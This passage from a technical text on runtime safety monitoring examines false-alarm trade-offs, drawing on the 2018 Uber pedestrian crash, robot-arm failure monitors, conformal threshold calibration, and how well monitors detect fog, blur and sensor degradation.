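Designers can also respond to false alarms by making the system slower to act. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the vehicle's design in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

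Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it delayed braking for one second. During this "action suppression", it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

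The vehicle's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and ignored her previous movements after each change. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 mph (70 km/h). The vehicle travelled about 19 metres during the delay, after which the system could not avoid the crash within its braking limits. Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph (63 km/h).

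Removing the delay alone would have made little difference to the impact speed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced it only to about 35 mph (56 km/h), because the braking force had to build up slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph (37 km/h).

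Braking earlier would also have given the woman more time to get clear. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. Assuming ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo had considered it incompatible with Uber's automated driving system because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands.

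The design relied on an attentive human to make up for the suppressed reactions. The operator had spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The first alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, so she had not ignored an earlier one.

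Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In the 18 months before the crash, its test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed hard braking. After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages, then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But it had also lowered its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph and changed how the software predicted people's movements, so the result does not show what removing the delay would have done at the old speed.

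### When is an alarm worth acting on?

*RESCUE* shows how to calculate how many false alarms a system can tolerate. It studies simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If an alarm sounds, the robot stops, someone resets the scene and the robot tries again.

The formula counts all costs in resets. It uses these quantities, with values for a model called OpenVLA-OFT and a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has made little progress for a while:

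| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail | 13.72% |
| d | Share of failures with an alarm | 87.9% |
| T_f | Length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
| t_d | Average time of a correct alarm | step 133.0 |
| t_fa | Average time of a false alarm | step 61.9 |
| T_s | Average length of the falsely stopped attempts, had they continued | 116.0 steps |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 resets |
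| C | Average cost of completing a task without a monitor | 0.2972 resets |

A failed attempt needs a reset whether or not an alarm sounds, so a correct alarm only saves the remaining time, c(T_f − t_d). A false alarm adds a reset and a new round of attempts, which costs 1 + C. It also replaces the time the attempt would have taken, T_s, with the time up to the alarm, t_fa. The monitor breaks even if its savings equal its losses:

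p × d × c(T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) × f* × [1 + c(t_fa − T_s) + C]

Here f* is the break-even false-alarm rate, as a share of the attempts that would have succeeded. Solving for it gives:

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + c(t_fa − T_s) + C]

With the published values, a correct alarm saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets, and a false alarm costs 1.241 resets. One false alarm therefore cancels out almost 14 correct ones:

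f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.241 = 1.01%

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, it would catch about 121 of 137 failures, saving 10.8 resets, but it would also stop 63 attempts that were going to succeed, adding 77.7 resets. The net increase is 0.0835 resets for each of the 800 tasks completed. With the monitor, each task uses 28% more resources than it would if the robot carried on until it succeeded or ran out of time.

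In the two main test conditions, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. The limit is this low because an undetected failure does little harm in this model. All 262 failures in the study were timeouts, in which the robot wasted time but broke nothing.

The result would change if failures caused damage. If each failure without an alarm also did damage equivalent to 0.6 resets, and every correct alarm came in time to prevent that damage, the break-even rate would rise to about 7.2% and the same monitor would roughly break even. Far more false alarms would be acceptable from a monitor that prevents collisions with pedestrians than from one that saves a robot some time, as long as the fallback was safe.

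The study assumed its costs instead of measuring them on real robots. It set the cost of a typical successful attempt at a tenth of the cost of a reset. The monitor still raised the cost of tasks when this value was anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets.

The failure rate also matters. The team weakened one model by disturbing its movements until 34% of attempts failed. In the weakened conditions, a monitor that reads the model's internal activations lowered the cost in three of six tests, by at most 0.043 resets per task. The factor p/(1 − p) is more than three times as large at a failure rate of 34% as at 13.72%.

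### Good scores for monitors that cost more than they save

*RESCUE* also checks whether ordinary metrics would have identified the monitors that fail to reduce cost. It applies five measures of detection and timing, including three versions of AUROC, to 15 combinations of monitor and test set. A combination passes on a measure if its score is better than a reference value with 95% confidence. This happened in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the 15 combinations passed the test of whether using the monitor cost less than never intervening. The 75 results are not independent because the test sets overlap.

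Episode length explains some of the good scores. Every failed episode lasted the full 220 steps, and successful ones were shorter. Elapsed time alone therefore separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000, although it contains no information about what the robot was doing. When the evaluation used only an early part of each episode, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

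Thresholds also transferred poorly to new tasks. The monitor from the first section, which had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% instead of the intended 5%, added about half a reset to the cost of every task. When the team instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test data. A rule that used only the step count, stopping every attempt still running at step 168, cost almost the same as never intervening and much less than the progress monitor.

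### The last recoverable moment

Stopping a failing attempt saves time, but an earlier alarm might have let it succeed. To find out how early the alarm would have to come, *RESCUE* recorded 1,562 attempts and stored the complete state of the simulator and the robot every 8 or 10 steps. It then restarted from these states 128,340 times. In some restarts the robot carried on with the task. In others it first followed a fixed recovery script, in which it paused, put down anything it was holding and pulled back its arm before resuming the task.

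The last recoverable moment is the latest saved state from which an available response still has an estimated probability of success of at least 50%. Of 66 failures by OpenVLA-OFT in the main test, only 14 had such a moment when the response was to let the robot carry on, typically at step 44 of 220. When the response was to run the recovery script, 33 had one, typically at step 64. In failed runs, the progress monitor raised its alarms at step 133 on average, which was usually too late for either response.

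The same state can therefore be recoverable with one response and unrecoverable with another. The script did not always help, and in one of the weakened conditions it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. Recoverability also did not always decline steadily, because a robot in a bad position sometimes moved into a better one.

Late alarms alone do not prove that a monitor has poor timing. For OpenVLA-OFT, the last recoverable moment was so early that alarms at random times also came after it in about 73% of recoverable failures. All of these results come from simulation with one simple recovery script, so a better recovery method could move that moment later.

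### Gentler and graded fallbacks

When the same alarms triggered the recovery script instead of a reset, the monitors' excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. But in the two main conditions, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. A gentler response reduces the cost of false alarms, but it also has to help when the alarm is correct.

This has a large effect on the break-even false-alarm rate. Suppose the script takes 30 steps, rescues 10% of the failures that trigger an alarm, and spoils 2% of the attempts that would have succeeded without interruption. Ignoring small differences in time, a correct alarm then saves about 0.13 resets and a false one adds about 0.057. With the same failure and detection rates as before, the robot would break even with false alarms on 32% of successful attempts instead of 1%. If the script rescued only 1% of the failures that trigger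 an alarm, the limit would fall to 3.2%.

The truck systems matched their responses to the urgency of the situation. They gave a mild warning if the truck followed too closely, gave a stronger one 2 to 2.5 seconds before a collision, and braked only in the most urgent cases. Svenson and colleagues found that less than 1% of the mild warnings came in situations that required an immediate reaction. Depending on the brand, the share was 9% or 15% for the stronger warnings and 31% or 60% for braking.

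These early systems could not brake for stationary objects. If the sample was representative, braking at each of the 8,604 warnings about such objects would have made the trucks brake needlessly about 8,400 times instead of 9. But the same limitation meant that they did not brake for a vehicle already stopped in the road.

A similar choice arises for the car with the camera. Slowing at 2 m/s² protects the driver behind, but the car then needs about 55 metres to stop from 50 km/h, which is far too long if a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead. A graded fallback could use two thresholds. At the lower one the car would slow gently to 30 km/h, and at the higher one it would brake hard. Driving for ten seconds at 30 km/h instead of 50 delays the car by only 4 seconds, so many false alarms would be acceptable at the lower threshold. Once the car has slowed to 30 km/h, it can stop in about 9 metres, so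 an alarm 15 metres from the pedestrian, which came too late in the earlier example, would leave almost 6 metres to spare.

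## How is the alarm threshold chosen when hazards are rare?

The right settings for the two thresholds of a graded fallback depend partly on how rare hazards are. Suppose a hazard occurs in one drive out of 10,000, and the car's monitor misses 5% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other drives. Over 10,000 drives, it raises an average of 0.95 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about one alarm in 106 is correct.

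An operator who checked ten alarms a day would see a real hazard about every 11 days, and would soon expect every alarm to be false. The monitor can still be useful to the car, because an alarm raises the probability of a hazard from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 106, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 200,000. The monitor raises about 105 false alarms for each miss it prevents, so it is worth using if a miss is more than about 105 times as harmful as a false alarm. The ratio of harms is far higher than this if a false alarm delays a passenger by 30 seconds and a miss can kill a pedestrian.

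### Weighing the two costs

To choose the threshold, designers have to know how likely a hazard is at each score. The fraction of all alarms that are correct is not enough, because alarms just above the threshold are less likely to be correct than the rest. Let p be the probability of a hazard before the monitor gives a score, and let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the probability densities of the score s in drives with and without a hazard. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hazard after a score of s are L(s) × p/(1 − p), where L(s) = f₁(s) / f₀(s) is the likelihood ratio.

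If the car drives on, the expected cost is the probability of a hazard times the cost of a miss, C_M. If it brakes, the expected cost is the probability of no hazard times the cost of a false alarm, C_F. Braking is cheaper when the odds of a hazard exceed C_F/C_M, which gives the rule:

L(s) > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − p)/p

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm and hazards occur in one in 10,000 drives, the right-hand side is almost exactly 1. The car should then brake as soon as a score is more typical of hazardous drives than of safe ones, even though a hazard is still very unlikely.

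To see the effect on error rates, suppose the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that a threshold with 1% false alarms misses 5% of hazards. The table gives the best threshold for four cost ratios. Costs are totals for 10,000 drives, measured in false alarms.

| Cost of a miss | Alarm if L exceeds | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Total cost at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
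| 100 | 100 | 20% | 0.08% | 29 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8.0% | 0.5% | 131 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 471 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 8.0% | 1,314 | 5,100 |

Without a monitor, the total cost is the cost of one miss, which is 100 in the top row. A monitor with 1% false alarms raises it to 105, while the same monitor with a higher threshold reduces it by 71%. The 1% threshold is the best choice only if a miss costs about 2,600 times as much as a false alarm.

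An error in p has the same effect as an error in the costs. If a miss has a cost of 10,000 but the designers think hazards are ten times rarer than they are, they will use the threshold from the row above and incur a cost of 850 instead of 471. Such an error is easy to make when hazards are rare, and p also changes with conditions, so it may be ten times higher in fog.

The rule's most important assumption is that the fallback prevents the harm. If braking prevents only half of the collisions, a correct alarm prevents half as much harm on average, and the likelihood ratio must be twice as high to justify braking. The loss assigned to a false alarm must also include any harm the fallback causes. In the first section's example, the fallback led to harm after one alarm in 200. If that harm is as bad as a miss, a false alarm is at least 1/200 as bad as a miss, however short the delay, and the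 car should brake only when L exceeds about 50, though a safer fallback would justify a lower threshold.

The rule also treats each drive as a single decision. But a car that receives ten frames a second can wait for a clearer score, although waiting leaves it less distance to stop.

### Rules that need less information

Few designers know p, C_M and the two score distributions, so they often use simpler rules.

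| Rule | What it controls | What it needs to know about hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of scores from safe drives | False alarms | Nothing |
| Neyman-Pearson | False alarms, with the best possible recall | How observations differ in hazards |
| Best F1 score | A balance of precision and recall | Labelled hazards in realistic proportions |
| Likelihood ratio with costs | Expected cost | Score distribution, frequency and cost |
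| Lowest closed-loop cost | Measured cost | Enough hazards to run with the fallback |

The quantile rule sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of safe drives exceed it. SelfOracle uses a version of this rule with a fitted gamma curve. The rule needs no recorded hazards, but for the same reason it gives no information about misses.

The Neyman-Pearson approach starts from the same false-alarm budget. A theorem shows that, among all monitors within this budget, one that thresholds the likelihood ratio catches the most hazards. The approach does not require p or the costs, but designers need examples or a model of hazards to construct the likelihood ratio. If they apply the budget to some other score, the method reduces to the quantile rule.

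F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. One miss therefore counts as much as one false alarm. F1 also depends heavily on the share of labelled drives that are hazardous. With the bell curves above, the threshold with the best F1 misses 2.3% of hazards if that share is half, and 53% if it is one in 10,000.

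The most direct rule is to run the system with many thresholds and keep the one with the lowest total loss from false alarms and misses. *RESCUE* measures this kind of loss with restarted simulations, but its robots failed often. If hazards occur in one drive out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 drives has a 90% chance of containing none. In a sample without hazards, the threshold with the lowest loss is one that never triggers an alarm.

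### Conformal calibration, step by step

Split conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold with a proven error rate, without assuming any shape for the score distribution. To limit false alarms, the engineers proceed as follows:

1. They run n safe episodes that played no part in training the monitor, and record the highest score in each.
2. They sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
3. They choose a false-alarm rate α and set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
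4. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold.

The proof requires that the new episode be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 episodes is equally likely. The new episode's highest score is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. With 999 safe episodes and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score, and a new safe episode exceeds it only if it ranks among the top 10 of 1,000. Frames within an episode need not be independent, because each episode contributes only one score.

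This procedure does not limit the miss rate. To do that, the engineers collect n hazardous episodes and record the highest score in each, up to the last moment when an alarm would still be in time. They rank these scores from lowest to highest. For a miss rate of ε, they set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)ε, with the position rounded down, and the monitor alarms at that score or above. With 19 hazards and ε = 5%, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The monitor then misses a new hazard only if that hazard's highest score is below all 19, which has a probability of 1 in 20.

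With fewer than 1/ε − 1 recorded hazards, where ε is the miss bound (19 hazards for a 5% bound), no recorded score is low enough, and the monitor must alarm all the time to keep its guarantee. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prove more generally that rules using only the ranking of scores have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε, where T is the number of recorded hazards. With nine hazards and a 5% miss bound, such a rule therefore raises false alarms on at least half of the safe cases. They recommend a small margin above the minimum number of hazards, or about 30 for a 5% bound.

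Thirty hazards is a small sample, but a car that meets a hazard once in 10,000 drives would need about 300,000 drives to collect it. Engineers can stage or simulate hazards instead. Hazards can make up any share of the recordings because the bound does not depend on how common they are, but the staged or simulated ones have to resemble real ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of hazards that the engineers might have recorded. With 19 recorded hazards, there is a 38% chance that the threshold misses more than 5% of hazards and a 14% chance that it misses more than 10%. The engineers would need 59 recorded hazards to be 95% confident that a threshold set at the lowest recorded score keeps misses below 5%. Luo and colleagues say that such confidence requires on the order of 1/ε² hazards, or about 600 by their formula, but that overstates the number needed for a threshold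 that catches every recorded hazard.

The bound is also an average over conditions. If one hazard in ten happens in rain, a monitor that misses half the hazards in rain and none in dry weather still meets a 5% bound. Luo and colleagues list guarantees for separate conditions as future work.

### What a miss guarantee costs

A conformal bound on the miss rate holds however poor the monitor's score is, but a poor score leads to more false alarms. Luo and colleagues showed this with a grasping robot whose monitor used a network's estimate of the chance that a grasp would succeed. When they replaced the estimate with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the monitor raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of good grasps.

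In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show the same effect with real sensors on a robot that pours rice. The robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either full or empty, and stopped if a learned model's predicted probability of a spill reached a threshold. They calibrated the threshold on 50 spills for a miss rate of 12%, which set it at the sixth-lowest probability the model predicted for those spills. Camera images did not show whether the bottle was full, so a model that used only the camera needed a threshold of 2%. With a touch sensor added, the threshold was 24%.

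| Monitor | Miss bound | Measured misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping, strict threshold | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Grasping, looser threshold | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Pouring, camera only | 12% | 14% | 82% |
| Pouring, camera and touch | 12% | 14% | 40% |

Both pouring monitors missed 7 of 50 spills, which is compatible with a true miss rate of 12%. The touch sensor helped only by reducing false alarms from 41 to 20 of 50 empty bottles. An evaluator who checked only the miss-rate guarantee would have seen no difference between the two monitors.

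Luo and colleagues got much better results on recorded city driving. Their monitor predicted the paths of nearby vehicles and warned if one would come too close. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, misses stayed within the bound and false alarms were well below 1% on one of the two datasets. Even so, at one hazard in 10,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would mean about 50 false alarms for every correct one.

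*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a conformal threshold and the best-F1 threshold on the same monitor, which compares camera images with a reference image to detect when a simulated vehicle has reached a certain place. The conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79, so the monitor missed 7% of events instead of 17% but made about twice as many false detections. F1 is about 0.85 in both cases, so a designer cannot use it to choose between the two thresholds. The event was fairly common in these tests. With a rare hazard, the same change would add far more false alarms for each miss it prevented.

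### Warning a test pilot

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, by Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), applies the method where engineers can simulate as many hazards as they like. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known, and need a warning early enough to abort. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot pushes the rudder fully one way and then the other, for a second each. The flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. Each simulated aircraft has slightly different, randomly drawn characteristics.

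The monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from its three most recent measurements and compares the prediction with states from earlier simulations. The score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe state minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger. Feldman and colleagues collected 50 unsafe flights and scored each against the other 49, which let them use the same flights to build and calibrate the monitor. For a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th-lowest of the 50 scores, and the monitor alarms at or below it.

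The procedure was repeated with ten different sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested on 500 trajectories. A flight counted as a miss if no alarm came at least 0.25 seconds before it reached the safety limit. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen bound, and the monitor still raised no alarm on most safe flights. It did better than versions without the prediction step. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, did at least as well, but it is available only because the safety limit in this test is so simple.

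The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is one more random draw from the simulated range. If its characteristics lie outside that range, the guarantee from the 50 simulated flights does not apply to it. The pilot's lead time is also short, at a sixth of the 1.5 seconds that the driver in the earlier rear-end example needed to react. Calibrating for a longer lead time would require using earlier scores, which are probably less distinctive.

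### Calibrating the threshold with the fallback

Sinha and colleagues calibrated their monitor for taxiing aircraft with the fallback already in place. They recorded 100 simulated runs in which a supervisor that knew the true position braked the aircraft at the first perception fault, defined as an error of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. From each run with a fault, they took one score at the moment the fault occurred. Because the same controller steered during calibration and testing, the situations at the first fault had the same distribution in both. In 900 further runs, the miss rate stayed within the bound at every risk tolerance they tried.

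The controller always keeps an emergency plan ready. This plan begins with the same command as the normal plan, so it is still available if the alarm comes one step later. In another simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down and kept a landing area on the near side within reach until it found a path to one on the far side. When a drone planned its emergency landing only after the fault occurred, it came down on the road.

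This design removes most of the harm a false alarm would cause, which justifies a lower threshold. A false alarm still causes a delay, which can be long because the method does not let the system return to normal operation after an alarm.

### When the calibration no longer applies

Exchangeability fails when the system meets conditions that differ from the recorded ones. In the bound by Sinha and colleagues, a total variation distance of 0.2 raises a 5% limit on misses to 25%. False-alarm limits also depend on exchangeability. Park and colleagues calibrate on successful robot attempts, with a separate threshold for each time step, but they also test on tasks absent from calibration, where exchangeability is doubtful. Their limits are loose even where the proof applies, since they average their results over permitted false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, while the robot in *RESCUE* broke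 even at about 1%.

A method labelled "conformal" does not always have a proven guarantee. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor, calibrates a conformal band around the scores of successful attempts but notes that the band has no guarantee when it is calibrated on a finite number of them.

Sometimes the engineers cause the change themselves. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a vehicle that records how others move around it, calculates a safety margin from the recordings and then drives with that margin. The others react to the more cautious driving, so the recordings no longer describe their behaviour. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A pedestrian may walk differently in front of a car that keeps more distance. New recordings then give a new margin, which changes the pedestrian's behaviour again.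 As one remedy, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) changes the controller in steps and adds a correction to the old threshold each time. The correction requires a bound on how much the scores can change from one controller to the next.

Alarms have a similar effect. Suppose the engineers calibrate both thresholds of the graded fallback on drives with the fallback switched off. The lower threshold keeps its guarantee for the first alarm, since the fallback hasn't affected the drive before then. After that alarm, the car slows to 30 km/h, so the scores used to decide whether to brake hard are computed at a lower speed and from a different view of the street. The engineers therefore need to calibrate the higher threshold on drives in which the gentle slowdown is already active.

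*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of test, which needs no calibration data. It monitors a learned function that measures how close a system is to danger. The safety proof assumes that this value never rises on average from one step to the next. The monitor tests this assumption with a running bet against it, starting with a stake of 1 that grows when the value rises and shrinks when it falls. If the assumption is true, the stake cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

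With α = 1%, the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 100. The limit on false alarms applies to the whole episode, however often the monitor checks, and needs no recorded hazards, but the test puts no limit on misses. Evidence also takes time to build up. If the stake grew by 10% at every step, it would take 49 steps to reach 100. At ten steps a second, that is almost five seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 68 metres. Cao and colleagues add that an alarm is evidence against the assumption and does not predict that the system is about to become unsafe.

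## How well do monitors detect changes in weather, lighting and sensor quality?

A threshold calibrated in clear weather keeps its guarantee only in clear weather, so engineers need to know whether a monitor can detect a change in conditions. Dense fog alters almost the whole camera image, and the best monitors rarely miss it. Light fog is much harder to detect, even though it may already be making the car's perception worse.

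### Why small changes are hard to detect

Fog hides distant objects first. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, simulate it with a formula for the share of an object's light that reaches the camera:

exp(−0.06 × s × d)

Here s is the fog's intensity, from 0 to 1, and d is the distance in metres. At an intensity of 0.25, the camera receives 86% of the light from a kerb 10 metres away, but 41% from a pedestrian 60 metres away. At full intensity, it receives 55% from the kerb and 3% from the pedestrian. In light fog, much of the image therefore looks almost normal while distant pedestrians fade.

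Scores vary even among clear images because of shade, glare and grey skies. If fog shifts the scores by less than this spread, the scores of clear and foggy images overlap and no threshold separates them. The table assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and gives the shift caused by fog in standard deviations.

| Shift caused by fog | AUROC | Foggy images missed at 5% false alarms | Foggy images missed at 0.1% false alarms |
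|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.76 | 74% | 98% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.92 | 36% | 86% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.98 | 9% | 54% |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.00 | 1% | 18% |

Despite its AUROC of 0.92, the monitor would miss more than a third of the foggy images even if the car could tolerate false alarms on 5% of frames. At ten frames a second, that is 1,800 false alarms an hour.

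Fog usually lasts for minutes, so a monitor could average its scores over several images. Averaging the scores of nine independent images would turn a shift of one standard deviation into a shift of three. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same street, so their scores are not independent. If the view took five seconds to change enough, collecting nine images would take 40 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 500 metres.

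In *OpenOOD v1.5*, near-OOD images mostly show new kinds of objects that resemble the known ones, rather than known objects in slightly different conditions. At least one dataset in each near group comes from the same source as the normal images, to keep differences in appearance small. For the largest OpenOOD benchmarks, the grouping depends on how hard detectors found each dataset. A good near-OOD score therefore doesn't measure how well a monitor detects light fog.

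### Extreme and moderate weather in a simulator

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) made an early comparison of strong and mild weather in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They used 265 failures of networks that keep a simulated car in its lane. Some happened in extreme weather, such as snow at night, and others in milder rain, fog or snow without a strong change in brightness. The rest happened in sunshine, with deliberately faulty networks.

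The comparison included SelfOracle, which scores how badly an autoencoder reconstructs an image, and ThirdEye, which scores maps of the image regions that influenced the steering. It also included ensembles of steering networks trained from different random starting points, and an ensemble's score is the variance of its networks' steering angles.

Grewal and colleagues looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. They summarised the results with the F3 score, which gives recall more weight than precision:

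F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

In the table, F3 is an average over the three times, while the last two columns give recall at three seconds.

| Monitor | F3, extreme | F3, moderate | Recall, extreme | Recall, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 92% | 76% | 89% | 62% |
| ThirdEye | 66% | 47% | 93% | 62% |
| 5-model ensemble | 87% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 10-model ensemble | 87% | 93% | 100% | 79% |
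| 50-model ensemble | 100% | 90% | 100% | 70% |

The two smaller ensembles had higher F3 scores in moderate weather than in extreme weather because their precision rose from 42% to more than 90%, which outweighed their loss of recall. F3 therefore gives a misleading picture of how well they detected failures.

Recall three seconds before the failure fell for all eight monitors in the study, by between 19 and 33 percentage points. One second before the failure, the monitors still detected 87% to 100% of failures in moderate weather, so milder weather mainly shortened the warning. At two seconds, which would be early enough for the braking car in the earlier examples, the 50-model ensemble detected every failure and ThirdEye detected 75%. A human driver who has to take over may need more than two seconds.

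These results probably overstate the monitors' performance, because Grewal and colleagues report each one at the confidence level that gave it the best score. The steering network and the simulated scenery are also much simpler than those of current systems. Later work tested larger networks on real photographs and found that light fog remained a problem.

### Foundation models on driving images

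Foundation models are large networks trained on huge and varied data. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested whether features from these models help detect unusual street scenes. The monitor passes each camera image through a foundation model, which turns it into a list of numbers, its features. It then estimates how common such features are among the training images and raises an alarm if they are too rare.

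The most successful estimates came from a normalising flow. This is a reversible function g that learns to turn the features of the training images into a standard bell-curve distribution with density N. The density of a new image's features is then

log p(f) = log N(g(f)) + log |det J(f)|

where the last term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around f.

Keser and colleagues treat normal images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of shifted images that the monitor accepts when it rejects 5% of normal ones. The table gives this miss rate for two foundation models, Grounding DINO (SwinB image network) and CLIP (RN50x64), each combined with a normalising flow.

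| Condition | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% |
| Synthetic rain on the lens | 0% | 4% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |

Grounding DINO never missed synthetic rain, but it missed about a third of the real rain scenes. The synthetic images have drops on the lens that distort the picture, whereas the real photographs only show rain in the surroundings. An evaluator who used only the synthetic images would conclude that the monitor detects all rain. CLIP missed fewer images than Grounding DINO in real fog and rain, but far more at night.

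The choice of density estimate matters as much as the choice of foundation model. When Keser and colleagues replaced the normalising flow with a Gaussian mixture, the miss rate with Grounding DINO in light fog rose from 36% to 79%.

They also tested seven existing detectors that read the outputs or internal values of a network that labels street scenes. In dense fog, six of them missed between 88% and 99% of images. By comparison, rejecting 5% of images at random would miss 95%. The worst detector, Energy, rejected foggy images less often than clear ones. The seventh, GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, missed only 6% of images in dense fog, but 94% of clear street scenes with artificially inserted objects.

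Keser and colleagues' results for fog are mixed, although they conclude that foundation models clearly outperform other networks. With the same ResNet-50 design and a normalising flow, the foundation model CLIP missed 53% of images in dense fog, while a network trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, missed 25%. With the SwinB design, a foundation model missed 0% and a network trained only on ImageNet missed 35%.

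Keser and colleagues also measured how much the monitor improves perception. In a test on images of Indian streets, the monitor rejected the three quarters of images that looked least like the German training images. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4%, a small improvement given how many images the monitor rejected.

### Blur and noise

Cameras can degrade in any weather, for example when a lens goes out of focus or a sensor produces more noise. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether monitors trained only on clean images can detect such faults. The tests applied up to 19 kinds of corruption to small photographs, each at five strengths.

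The CovariateFlow monitor splits an image into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blurring removes. A normalising flow then computes how probable this detail is, given the blurred version. This probability alone is a poor score because noise lowers it, but blur removes detail and can make an image seem more probable than a clean one. On one of the two datasets, the probability alone gave an average AUROC of 0.26, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

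Viviers and colleagues therefore added a second quantity, the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability reacts to small changes in the pixels. The final score adds up how far both quantities are from their usual values, in either direction:

score = |log p(x) − μ₁| / σ₁ + |‖∇ log p(x)‖ − μ₂| / σ₂

The values μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations on clean training images. With this score, unusually smooth images also count as abnormal.

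| Corruption strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 32 × 32 pixel images | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, 64 × 64 pixel images | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

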